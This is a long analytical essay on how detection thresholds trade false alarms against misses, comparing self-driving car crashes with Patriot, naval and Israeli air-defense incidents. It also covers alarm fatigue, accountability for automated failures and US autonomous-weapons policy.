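Sirens for both real and false threats continued through 2026. In April, a Hezbollah drone attack sent thousands of people in the Western Galilee to shelters, and the military lost contact with the drone after firing at it (JNS, *Hezbollah drone attack sends thousands to shelters in northern Israel*, 2026). On November 23, a false identification set off sirens in two border villages (Israel National News, *IDF*, 2026). Early in the war with Iran that spring, 10 of the 19 sirens in the northern town of Kiryat Shmona were for suspected drones (Ynet, *Want to take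 a shower?*).

The military has also tried to make each alert less disruptive. In the 12-day war with Iran in 2025, one missile could set off sirens across a whole city. By 2026 the military was using AI to warn smaller areas, as Ifrah (2026) reported in *Israel using AI to fine-tune air raid alert system*. Narrower warnings suit ballistic missiles, which follow predictable paths. They are less useful for a drone that has vanished from radar, because the area it might have reached keeps growing. The military instead lengthened the warning time for rockets and drones for 49 northern communities, according to JNS's *IDF extends alert times for 49 northern Israeli communities* (2026).

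### Do people stop taking shelter?

The main argument against the wider sirens is alarm fatigue. If people ignore sirens, a looser threshold can leave them less safe even though the air force misses fewer drones.

The largest study, *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine* (Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak, 2023), used location data from 17 million mobile devices, about 60% of those in Ukraine. It compared how far people moved in the 10 minutes before and the 30 minutes after each of 3,256 air-raid alerts between March and September 2022. Movement rose sharply after an alert, but the increase was much smaller in the last three months than at the start.

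The team then tested several explanations for the falling response. The data did not support the idea that people had learned to shelter nearby, for example in a basement or behind two interior walls. The phones' altitude data showed less movement underground as the war went on, and the response fell just as much among people who were away from home. False alarms did not seem to explain the decline either, because the response fell about equally in areas where many recent alerts had proved false and in areas where few had.

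Response did fall further where people had recently spent more hours under alert. For Israel, this suggests that counting false sirens may miss part of the problem. Presuming that a lost drone is still flying lengthens alerts, and warning every town on its possible path spreads them more widely. Both practices add hours under alert even when the drone is real.

Van Dijcke and colleagues estimated that the alerts prevented between 1,269 and 1,617 civilian casualties, equal to 35–45% of the number that occurred. If people had kept responding as they did at first, they might also have avoided 8–15% of the casualties in the later period. These estimates assume that the early link between movement and casualties was causal and stayed the same. The team also could not randomly assign false alarms, so areas with more of them may have differed in other ways. Even so, the results support sounding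 alerts, because the estimated benefit was several times the loss from fatigue.

Two surveys from the 2014 war in Gaza found no sign of alarm fatigue in Israel. In *Emotions, Risk Perceptions and Precautionary Actions of Citizens During a Military Operation* (2018), compliance with the instructions was higher closer to Gaza, where people had heard more alarms. About 80% of respondents living within 40 km had heard more than ten, compared with 48% of those farther away. *Is staying out of bomb-shelters a human-automation interaction issue?* (2016) likewise found less complacency in areas with more experience of rockets. In the 2018 survey, 61.8% of people with a protected room at home said they always followed the instructions, compared with 48.5% of those without one.

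These surveys are weak evidence about false alarms. People near Gaza heard more sirens because they faced more rockets, and they were also more afraid, which would make them more careful. The first survey left out Arab citizens, and both surveys relied on what people said they did. The war lasted weeks, whereas the Ukrainian decline appeared over months. The surveys do suggest that people keep responding to frequent alarms while the danger feels real.

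Research on weather warnings addresses false alarms more directly, and its results conflict. In a laboratory experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn, described in Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015), people decided over many rounds whether to salt a town's roads on the advice of a computer that was sometimes wrong. Very frequent false alarms made them less likely to follow the advice (the "cry wolf" effect). But a slightly lower false-alarm rate made no significant difference, and telling people the probability of ice improved their decisions more. The task was hypothetical and very different from deciding whether to carry a child to a shelter at night.

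Outside the laboratory, *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, by Simmons and Sutter, found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where more warnings had been false. *Cry Wolf Effect?*, by Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), surveyed residents of the southeastern states and found that neither the actual share of false warnings in a county nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took shelter. People who thought more warnings were false were more likely to take shelter. The first study measured deaths but had to infer that people had ignored warnings. The second asked people what they did, so it relied on honest and accurate answers. Both results are compatible with a modest cry-wolf effect.

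As a rough calculation, suppose a stricter setting warns people of 80% of drone strikes and 60% of those warned take shelter, so that 48% are protected. A looser setting that warns of 95% protects more people as long as more than about 51% of those warned take shelter. If drones were the only danger, Israel's policy could therefore protect more people despite a noticeable loss of trust in the alerts.

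But people hear rocket sirens too, and those alerts outnumber drone alerts by more than eight to one. If false drone sirens make people slower to shelter from rockets as well, most of the harm will come from rockets, and the tolerable loss is much smaller. Because 95% of rockets already produce a warning, any drop in sheltering from them has no offsetting gain. Every siren also does some direct harm. *Injuries while seeking shelter during air-raid sirens* (2026) documents people hurt on their way to shelter, and the *Ninety Second Nation* letter raises the issue of broken sleep's effect on public health.

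## What the driving and air-defense cases share and where they differ

Israel's air force began sounding sirens on weaker evidence after a drone it missed killed four soldiers. Similarly, Uber removed its braking delay after its car killed a pedestrian. The table compares these two cases with the other four, using separate rows where one case includes different errors.

| Case | Error the setting guarded against | Error that happened | Time available | Who came to harm | Is the action reversible? |
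|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | False alarm | Miss | 5.6 seconds from detection, 1.2 from recognizing the emergency | A pedestrian, who died | Yes |
| Tesla, Florida trailer, 2016 | False alarm | Miss | At least 7 seconds | The car's driver, who died | Yes |
| Tesla, phantom braking | Probably a miss | False alarm | Seconds | No collisions identified | Yes |
| Cruise and Zoox robotaxis | Probably a miss | False alarm | Seconds | People following behind | Yes, unless someone hits the car first |
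| Patriot, 2003 | Miss | False alarm | About a minute for the Tornado, seconds for the F/A-18 | Three airmen, who died | Barely |
| USS Stark, 1987 | False alarm | Miss | About 4 minutes after the jet turned toward the ship | 37 sailors, who died | Radio warning yes, missile barely |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Miss | False alarm | About 7 minutes | 290 people on an airliner, who died | Barely |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Miss | False alarm | Unclear; full radar coverage had only just returned | Two aviators, who ejected | Barely |
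| Israeli drone alerts, 2024–25 | False alarm | Miss | About 6 minutes (Tel Aviv) to half an hour (Binyamina) | Five dead, dozens injured | Siren yes, interceptor barely |

The error in every row is the opposite of the one the setting was meant to prevent. The tradeoff makes this pattern likely, but the choice of cases exaggerates it because inquiries are held after failures. The table omits the nine missiles that Patriot engaged in 2003 and the needless hard stops that Uber's delay may have prevented. It also omits the US braking standard, which is meant to prevent misses but has no results yet because no carmaker has had to comply.

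### The case for the parallel

The argument that cars and air-defense systems face the same problem rests on four premises: real threats are rare, they look much like harmless things, somebody fixes the setting in advance, and the person expected to correct mistakes has little time. Mary Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who studies robotics, gave a short version of the argument when she told the Carnegie Council (2021) that a thermostat's wrong guess does little harm, but a fighter jet's wrong guess about a target or a car's about a pedestrian can kill.

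Threats were rare in both Tempe and Iraq. About 16,800 vehicles a day drove north on the road where Herzberg died. If traffic was similar over the previous ten years, that is about 60 million trips, and the NTSB found no pedestrian deaths or injuries on that stretch in that time. Some drivers must have braked for people crossing, so hazards were more common than crashes, but a car there would still seldom have needed emergency braking. Over Iraq, coalition aircraft made about 4,600 flights for each missile that Patriot engaged.

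The base rate is much steadier on roads than in war. A carmaker can use last year's driving to estimate how often a pedestrian will step out next year. An enemy can launch no missiles one day and hundreds the next, so a threshold that suited a quiet week may be badly wrong a few hours later. An enemy can also disguise an attack or exploit the weaknesses of machine vision, which ordinary road users seldom do. Cummings raised this danger in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019).

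In both fields, different objects can produce similar evidence. Uber's software mistook a woman pushing a bicycle for a vehicle, and Patriot's mistook a descending Tornado for a missile. Air defense has one advantage, since a crew can query an aircraft's IFF transponder, while a pedestrian carries nothing similar. When the equipment works, a reply is better evidence than almost anything a camera could provide. When it fails, the crew loses this advantage, and relying on IFF becomes dangerous if they do not know about the failure, as on Gettysburg.

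The clearest examples of settings fixed in advance are Uber's one-second delay, Tesla's radar filter and Patriot's classification criteria. On the warships and in Israel, people judged each aircraft as it came, but training can also set a person's threshold. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) quotes a 1991 Navy training manual that warned crews their IFF equipment might be faulty. The manual told them to send aircraft to look at a contact that did not reply, but if time was short, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". It thus set a low threshold for the situation in which crews had the least evidence.

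Kahn and colleagues also compare the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. Both systems can identify a target and fire without a person's approval, but the Army relied heavily on the automatic mode, while the Navy preferred to have sailors decide. Both services shot down aircraft they should not have, and Kahn and colleagues conclude that neither policy removes the risk. That conclusion is fair, although there are too few incidents to show which policy is safer. Their treatment of Vincennes as a case of bias against the machine is less convincing, because the crew misread Aegis's data or failed to look at it more than they distrusted the system.

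The parallel with the most support from people who know both fields is the reliance on a human fallback. Paul Scharre, a military analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, chose Tesla's Autopilot as one of three case studies for a Breaking Defense article on people working with automation. He called it unreasonable to expect a person to "do nothing 99 percent of the time, and then leap in". In the same article, Igor Cherepinsky, who directed autonomy programs at the helicopter maker Sikorsky, admitted that designers hand control back to the human when they do not know how to do something.

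The cases differed in how much time people had to act. Cummings points out that even a fully attentive person needs about half a second to see a problem and act. At 44 mph, a car covers almost 10 meters in that time. Half a second hardly matters to a crew with a minute to decide. The crew that fired on the Tornado instead lacked outside information and practice in doubting the computer.

The human errors also differed. Uber's operator failed to act because the automation raised no alarm, whereas the Patriot crew acted on the automation's wrong advice, two kinds of error that Kahn and colleagues distinguish. Uber later installed a camera that chimes when the operator looks away. Such a camera might have saved Herzberg, but it would not have helped the Tornado, because the Patriot crew was watching its screen.

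### What a delay does

The strongest objection to the parallel is that the two cases support opposite lessons about waiting. Uber's software waited one second and lost most of its remaining chance to brake. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary, if the Patriot crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A rule such as "always confirm before acting" would therefore have helped in the Patriot case and done harm in the Uber case.

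Part of the explanation is how much time was left. Uber's pause used more than four-fifths of the 1.2 seconds between when the system recognized the emergency and the impact. The same pause would have taken less than 2% of the minute the Patriot crew had.

The cases also differ in how much waiting could reveal. The Tornado was about to do something that a missile would not, so every few seconds brought evidence that could settle whether it was one. Herzberg kept walking, and Uber's software had already discarded most of its several seconds of data on her movements, so one more second was unlikely to help much.

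The harm from each error matters too. Suppose that one alarm in 20 is real for both systems, and that for Patriot, waiting 20 seconds would reveal 70% of the friendly aircraft but let an extra 10% of real missiles through. In 100 alarms, waiting would save about 66 friendly aircraft and let through an extra half a missile on average. Waiting would be the better choice unless letting one missile through was more than about 130 times as bad as shooting down one friendly aircraft.

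If the car waited one second before braking at each of 100 alarms, it would avoid up to 95 needless hard stops but make five real crashes worse. NHTSA's figures for Cruise show one crash with injuries for every 1,900 or so hard stops, so 95 stops would cause about 0.05 such crashes. Waiting would make sense only if a crash caused by a hard stop did about 100 times as much harm as the extra harm from hitting a pedestrian at 39 mph instead of 23 mph. Earlier braking with a higher jerk limit might have reduced the impact speed by that much in Tempe.

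These alarm rates are invented, and Cruise's city streets were slower than the road in Tempe. Even if hard stops were ten times as dangerous, waiting would still be the worse choice for the car. But the result depends on how many alarms are real. If only one in 2,000 were real, waiting and braking at once would do about equal harm at Cruise's rate, treating the two kinds of crash as equally bad. That is the best defense of Uber's delay, but nobody has published how often its 2018 software raised false alarms.

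The value of waiting depends on whether the next observation will arrive before the last useful moment to act and is likely to change the decision, not simply on whether the system is a car or a weapon. A crew facing a ballistic missile gains almost as little from a pause as a car about to hit someone, and Stark's crew had minutes to act but waited too long. A Tesla that detects a distant shadow on an empty highway has time to check again before it brakes.

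Uber and the Patriot commanders tried much the same remedy: they put a hold between the computer's judgment and the action, so that the system or a person could check the judgment first. Uber's hold ended automatically after one second, which was too long for the emergency. The Patriot hold kept launchers on standby with no time limit, but it failed when an officer lifted it without realizing that this would fire the missiles.

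### Actions that cannot be taken back

A car that brakes for no reason can release the brakes and recover, unless someone behind has already hit it. Tesla drivers usually released the brakes themselves by pressing the accelerator, after losing 10 or 20 mph. The crashes in which motorcyclists ran into Zoox's test cars are important, even though there were few, because releasing the brakes could not undo them.

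According to Hawley, a Patriot operator can abort a missile in flight. An Army board concluded that the officer at the command center had enough evidence to abort the one that killed Lieutenant White, and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considered this hindsight. The crew thought it had fired at a ballistic missile, and he doubts it ever knew for certain that it had engaged an F/A-18.

Hawley's argument that the abort option is a weak safeguard is the more convincing one, because an operator has only seconds to discover that the launch was a mistake, usually with the same screen and label that led to it. Cummings makes a similar point about bombs and missiles that send back video until impact. The pilot can in principle steer them away from a wrong target, but time pressure and stress make that a poor safeguard.

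A miss, by contrast, cannot be undone in either field, as with the failures to brake for Herzberg and to defend Stark. So in driving usually only a miss is irreversible, whereas in air defense both errors are. By the rule for the best cut-off, this justifies braking on weaker evidence than firing, if threats are about equally common in both fields and a miss does similar harm.

Air defense has actions comparable to light braking, such as a radio call, a turn to bring guns to bear, or a siren. Uber's car could also slow gradually, but the software suppressed that along with hard braking. Starting to slow gradually 1.2 seconds before impact would have removed little speed, but it would also have done almost no harm if the alarm was false, so there was little reason to wait for confirmation.

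### Who bears each error

In driving, both errors can hurt road users. A pedestrian may die when the software fails to detect her, and a motorcyclist may be hurt when the car brakes for nothing. The same person may be a pedestrian on one day and a motorcyclist on another. The risks are not perfectly even, since people inside a car are well protected when it hits a pedestrian, and Uber's operator was unhurt. But no group of road users consistently gains from one error and loses from the other, as a weapon's crew can.

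In war, a miss harms the people the system is defending, including its own crew, while a false alarm harms others, such as a friendly pilot or the passengers of an airliner. The crew that shot down the Tornado believed that a missile was coming straight at them, and the captain of Vincennes believed that an Iranian fighter was attacking his ship. Anyone in that position, however careful, has a strong reason to fire on weak evidence. A robotaxi's software does not fear for its own safety, although its designers may pay more attention to passengers who complain about rough braking than to pedestrians the car might hit.

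Israel's sirens are closer to the driving cases than to Patriot, because the public suffers from both false sirens and missed drones, and the military can call off an alert. Israel's interceptors are closer to Patriot, because a wrong shot would hit a pilot or airline passengers who gained nothing from the quick decision. It is therefore more useful to group the cases by kind of action than by field, since the same air-defense unit can take both kinds.

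### Which cases say more about autonomous weapons?

People have compared automated driving with air defense mainly because of a debate over autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without further approval from a person. They disagree about whether to learn from self-driving cars or from older air defenses.

*What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026) argues that militaries can learn from driverless cars. Most AI in weapons still follows written rules, but militaries are working to add neural networks, which learn patterns from data. Driverless cars already depend on such networks, and companies must report their crashes, while militaries seldom share their failures. In 2019, Cummings described Patriot and Israel's Iron Dome as mainly automated rather than autonomous, because they apply fixed rules to clear data. She saw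 the flaws of machine vision in driverless cars as the chief obstacle to autonomous weapons. In one test she cites, software that recognized a school bus on the road failed when the bus was in an unusual position, such as on its side. Vehicles on a battlefield are often in unusual positions.

Cummings attributes 50% of the 2023 California crashes involving self-driving cars to possible false detections, in which the car braked for something that was not there and another vehicle hit it from behind. She attributes 33% to unexpected actions by other people, 10% to missed detections, and 7% to planning mistakes. Among human drivers, only about 30% of crashes involve being hit from behind.

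But the share of rear-end crashes can rise without any false braking. If human drivers have 100 crashes and are hit from behind in 30 of them, a self-driving car that avoids 40 of the other 70 but is still hit from behind 30 times will have 30 rear-end crashes out of 60, or 50%. Cummings's word "possible" is therefore important. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* gives the example of a car braking for a shadow. Tesla's complaint records suggest that this does happen, but we can't infer how often from the 50% figure.

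Her argument about testing is more persuasive. She reports that developers had anticipated only the two smallest categories, missed detections and planning mistakes, and that the other problems emerged on real roads. She concludes that if weapons are tested only in simulation, similar problems will go undiscovered until battle. She acknowledges that researchers already knew about false detections, so the surprise was probably how often they occurred. Patriot's record still supports her conclusion, since errors like those of 2003 appeared in later tests when events departed from the script.

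Hawley applies the lessons of air defense to cars. He wonders whether developers of self-driving cars know the history of systems like Patriot or assume that "that old stuff doesn't apply". He thinks the job left to the human is difficult whatever the technology. In January 2017, 14 months before the crash in Tempe, he warned that a driver who was doing something else would not be able to take over quickly in an unusual situation. In that crash, Uber's operator looked up about a second before impact and did not brake until after it.

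Bode and Watts also want the debate to begin with air defense, which at least 89 militaries use. They dispute the view that strict limits on where and how these systems may fire make them unproblematic. The Tornado shootdown supports them, since the battery fired within its rules and the limits were too loose. But Watts concedes in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a 2023 submission to a British parliamentary inquiry, that public sources usually cannot confirm what role an operator plays in a strike. He also notes that American diplomats cite the same decades of practice to argue that autonomous functions are nothing new. The precedent alone does not settle whether more autonomy is acceptable.

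The Uber crash was less purely a machine-learning failure than it seems in the argument over learned and rule-based systems. Uber's development relied on machine learning, and the shifting labels for Herzberg look like the sort of error it produces. But the NTSB's account of the software also describes rules that engineers must have chosen, such as the one-second delay and the erasing of an object's history when its label changed. Those rules turned an uncertain label into a collision at 39 mph. Cummings summarizes the problem in *Deploying AI*, a set of slides: "Human errors in operation get replaced with human errors in coding".

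Patriot's classification criteria were fixed, written rules that were too broad, so its failures are good evidence about what happens when a fixed rule acts on an uncertain label, even if the label comes from a neural network. The driving cases are better evidence about how a learned classifier gets labels wrong, because engineers can read a written rule and narrow it, as the British board wanted for Patriot, but no one can list in advance every shadow, glare or odd angle that a learned classifier will mistake for something else.

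Sources also disagree about whether such accidents are avoidable. Hawley calls them "normal accidents", failures that a complex system will sooner or later produce through unexpected interactions. *Machine Failing* (2024), which examines Vincennes and Patriot among other cases, attributes them to the way militaries develop software. It describes an earlier Patriot failure in which the system lost tracking precision because the computer had run too long without a restart. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer that long. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), likewise calls brittleness a design problem, not an operator problem.

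The Uber crash fits this explanation well, since Uber trained its operators for jaywalkers but did not design its software to expect them. The false track near Karbala fits Hawley's explanation better, because the pilot would not have died without the combination of radar interference, an automatic mode and a misunderstood order. Even in that case, another unit had already seen false tracks, and the Army had not passed on the warning.

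Driving is not the harder problem, or the more instructive one, in every respect. Chatham House, the British policy institute, points out that a drone can navigate with maps, radar and satellite positioning, while a car must also keep track of every nearby vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist. But this comparison covers only navigation. Air defense also requires deciding whether a radar track is a missile or a friendly aircraft, which was difficult even in nearly empty sky.

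Some comparisons came too early to be worth much. Nautilus' *The Case Against an Autonomous Military* cited the Uber crash and a fatal Tesla crash within about a month of the crashes, before the NTSB had explained either. In March 2026, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* linked the loss of three F-15s to the risks of AI in weapons and reported a general consensus that a Patriot was responsible. It also mentioned a report blaming a Kuwaiti fighter jet, which later press accounts have supported.

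## Who sets the threshold and who answers for the result

In each of these cases, no single person chose the rates of false alarms and missed detections. Engineers wrote the software or the classification criteria, managers or commanders decided how to use them, and an operator or crew had the last few seconds to intervene. The people who had to deal with the errors seldom knew the most about them.

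### Four chains of decision

Uber's engineers chose the one-second delay and the limits on braking, and its managers decided that one operator per car was enough. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck program, wrote to senior executives that the test cars were routinely in accidents that caused damage, The Information reported that December. Arizona's regulators had asked for very little. The NTSB later recommended that the state require every developer to submit an application with a plan for crashes and inattentive operators. It also recommended that NHTSA require developers to file safety self-assessments and evaluate them. Neither recommendation mentions a threshold or an error rate.

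Uber's engineers could count false alarms every day but had almost no way to know how often the software would miss a pedestrian. To show with 95% confidence that it missed fewer than 1% of people who walked in front of the car, they would have needed about 300 such encounters in a row without a miss, and on public roads each encounter would have put somebody at risk.

Patriot had the longest chain of responsibility. Its developers included the automatic mode because the logic was available from Safeguard and might be useful in a major war, and commanders came to rely on it after 1991. In 1992, Hawley urged the system's developers and training developers to be cautious, but he "got nowhere".

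| System | Who set the balance | Who had evidence about errors | Who was told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Engineers (delay and braking limits), managers (one operator) | Uber, mostly about false alarms | The operator heard an alert only when the delay ended |
| Tesla | The company; drivers choose only the timing of warnings | Tesla, with gaps in its data | NHTSA, when it asks, and partly in confidence |
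| Patriot, 2003 | Contractor and Army developers (criteria), commanders (automatic mode and rules of engagement) | Developers and testers | Crews' training left out the known errors |
| Israeli drone alerts | Air force commanders (policy), operators (each label) | The air force | The public heard that false alarms would rise, without figures |

Israel is the only one of the four cases where the people exposed to the errors learned in advance which kind would become more common, and the announcement came only after a deadly miss.

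### Is choosing a threshold a value judgment?

The rule for the best cut-off includes the harm of a miss relative to that of a false alarm, which no sensor can measure. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether experts should make that kind of judgment. Richard Rudner, in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), argued that they cannot avoid it:

1. Scientists, as part of their work, accept or reject hypotheses.
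2. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis.
3. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
5. Judging how bad a mistake would be is a value judgment, so scientists make value judgments as part of their work.

For example, Rudner argued that we should want more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

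The argument also applies to a detector whose hypothesis is "this track is a missile". The system has to treat some signals as real or it would never act, and the evidence for missiles and friendly aircraft overlaps. In the worked example near the start, the detector caught 77 threats in 100 at one setting and 49 at another, and each setting was best for a different weighting of the two errors. More data would improve the estimates of those rates, but it would not show which weighting was right.

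Isaac Levi (1960) replied that scientists can accept a hypothesis by standards internal to research, such as the wish to find truth and avoid error, whatever anyone later does with it. That may be right about physics, but it does not apply to emergency braking, where the only purpose of accepting the hypothesis is to brake.

Richard Jeffrey had already attacked the first premise in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). He thought scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and leave the decision to whoever has to act. He pointed out that one hypothesis can bear on several decisions with different stakes. A doctor deciding whether to give a child a polio vaccine and a vet deciding whether to give it to a monkey may need different levels of assurance of its safety, so no single verdict can serve both. Israel's air force had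 this problem when it used one label to decide both whether to sound sirens and whether to launch interceptors.

Rudner had anticipated the objection. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90%, and must have judged the evidence for that hypothesis strong enough. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of belief is different from accepting a claim about it.

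Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) makes a stronger case against Jeffrey, because it concerns the steps before any probability exists. Scientists can err when they choose methods, sort observations into categories and interpret the results. Douglas's main example is research on whether dioxin causes cancer, in which pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers and counted different numbers of tumors. Counting the borderline cases as tumors risks overstating the danger, and leaving them out risks understating it. Douglas argues that scientists have the same duty as everyone else to consider the foreseeable harm of their mistakes, so values have a proper role in these earlier choices too.

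### Deciding before the emergency

Jeffrey's division of labor works when a forecaster reports a 30% chance of ice to a town official who has all afternoon to decide whether to salt the roads. When a car is 1.2 seconds from an impact, nobody has time to read a probability and weigh the stakes, so somebody must decide beforehand what the car will do at each level of evidence.

Even so, the objection is partly right. Engineers can measure and report how many misses come with each false-alarm rate, as they did for nine combinations of settings in the simulated car's braking module. Someone with the authority to choose can then weigh the harms and pick a setting months before the emergency. Jeffrey's argument is therefore a good reason to separate measuring from choosing, but the choice still requires a value judgment.

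The separation fails if an earlier stage of the system has discarded the uncertainty. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, with no indication of how likely the label was to be right. One can estimate that likelihood in hindsight, because the crews fired on one friendly aircraft with that label in about 41,000 flights. If commanders had expected one real attack by such missiles over the same period, the label would have had about an even chance of being correct. If they had put the chance of any such attack at one in ten, it would have been correct about 9% of the time. A crew shown "9%" might still have fired, but it would have had a reason to look again.

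Uber's software had a similar flaw, which illustrates Douglas's point. The software predicted the wrong path for Herzberg, so even a manager who understood the stakes perfectly could not have made up for the error by choosing a better braking threshold.

A decision made years in advance also has to allow for changes in the base rate. The Army's developers in the 1980s could not have known that Iraqi aircraft would stay on the ground in 2003, but commanders could watch for them. Hawley calls the automatic mode "mostly an all-or-none operating mode" with few points at which operators could influence an engagement. Commanders who learned that a threat had become rarer could not simply require stronger evidence before a launch. They could switch modes or, as they did after the Tornado, keep the launchers on standby.

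### Who was held to account

Only the operator faced criminal charges over Herzberg's death. Prosecutors in the county where the crash happened had a conflict of interest, so Sheila Polk, the Yavapai County attorney, took the case. In March 2019 she wrote a short letter saying there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, but did not explain why. A grand jury charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide in 2020. Her lawyers said she had been checking work messages, not watching a television show. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

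Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. Because of the settlement and the plea, no jury compared Vasquez's conduct with the company's choices.

In 2019, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon. The driver had been reaching for his phone with his foot on the accelerator. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found the driver two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

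Punishment in the armed forces has been uneven. The crew that shot down the Tornado had followed the rules and faced no discipline. An Army board recommended a reprimand in the F/A-18 case, which seemed unfair to Hawley, partly because the crews in both incidents did what the Army had trained them to do. The captain of the Gettysburg lost his command.

After the attack on the Stark, the Navy reprimanded Captain Brindel and the officer in charge of the combat information center, and Brindel lost his command and retired early. Captain Rogers of the Vincennes kept his command and later received a medal for his service in it. The United States paid $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims in 1996 without admitting liability. An officer comparing the two captains might have concluded that holding fire was riskier for his career than firing. The Gettysburg case suggests the opposite,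 but three cases are too few to show what officers learned.

Punishing the person nearest the event might make the next operator more attentive, but it gives the company or program office that chose the threshold no reason to change it. The Miami verdict did give Tesla a reason, because it made the company liable for part of the damages.

### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist of technology, named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator with limited control over an automated system similarly absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. Two of her main cases are the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. She argues that accounts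 of both accidents concentrated on the operators' errors and paid less attention to how the system had shaped those errors.

Experiments disagree about whether people assign blame this way. Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, found that people blamed the driver more when the driver and car shared control and both erred. Liu and Du (2022), in *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation*, found that people judged a crash more harshly when automation had caused it, and blamed the automation and its makers more. Both studies used descriptions of imaginary crashes, and they provide little evidence about prosecutors, who also have to consider what they can prove.

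The concept also leaves open whether the operator deserved the blame. Vasquez had more control than Elish's description implies, since an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. She was at fault, but that does not reduce the fault of the managers who gave one person a task that people are known to do badly and then seldom checked how she did it. A criminal case against one defendant obscures this by making blame look like a fixed amount to be divided up.

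The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had very little control, but nobody punished it, so no one in particular was held responsible for the two airmen's deaths. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a term Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004 for machines that learn. The loss of the Tornado shows that a gap can also arise with fixed rules, if enough people each make a small part of the decision.

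### How well people monitor automation

Uber relied on the operator to catch what the software missed, though research had for decades given reasons to doubt that operators would. Norman Mackworth (1948), who was studying the problems of wartime radar operators, had people watch a clock-like pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour.

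Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) tested how well people monitor automation in a simple flight simulator. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and sometimes failed. They caught about four in five of its failures when its reliability kept changing, but about a third when its reliability stayed constant. When they had nothing to do but watch the gauges, they did well in both conditions, so they seem to have missed failures because their attention was divided. Uber's operator, on a familiar route with a phone beside her, was in nearly the worst position to catch a failure.

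Watching the road is not always enough either. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues, several of them at Volvo, had 76 people supervise a highly reliable car on a test track for about half an hour before it failed to avoid an object in the lane. Twenty-one of them (28%) hit the object even though they were watching the road and had their hands on the wheel. They had apparently expected the car to avoid it.

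Such figures matter for setting the threshold. Suppose that engineers accept a 10% miss rate in the software because they expect the operator to catch 95% of the misses. The car and operator together should then miss 0.5% of hazards. If the operator catches only a third of the software's misses, the combined miss rate is 6.7%, about 13 times as high, and the reduction in false alarms would no longer seem to justify the threshold.

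Air-defense crews have a similar job. Bode and Watts argue that automation has turned them from active controllers into passive supervisors with "minimal but impossibly complex roles", which sets them up to fail. They want strict training but warn that it won't be enough on its own. Hawley is more hopeful, and attributes the Patriot losses in large part to poor preparation. Laboratory results favor Bode and Watts, because people miss rare failures even after practice. Training can still teach a crew which labels to doubt, and the crew that shot down the Tornado lacked that knowledge.

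### What the rules require

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. The policy does not ban such weapons or require a "human in the loop", a phrase that does not appear in it, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained before the revision. New autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials unless exempt. Weapons must also be tested realistically, and commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

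The directive exempts systems from the senior review if operators supervise them and they defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. Patriot and the Phalanx gun appear to qualify, so the class of weapons with the longest record of shooting at friendly aircraft would probably be exempt. The directive sets no acceptable rate for either error and does not require tested rates to be published. It assigns duties to many offices but names no individual as responsible for the threshold. Human Rights Watch (2023) asked for transparent reviews and limits on waivers.

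"Appropriate levels" has no agreed definition. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that American diplomats defended the vagueness in 2016 because the right level depends on the situation. This is partly reasonable, since a crew facing a ballistic missile has less time than one watching a slow drone. But somebody then has to set the level for each situation, and the directive doesn't specify who.

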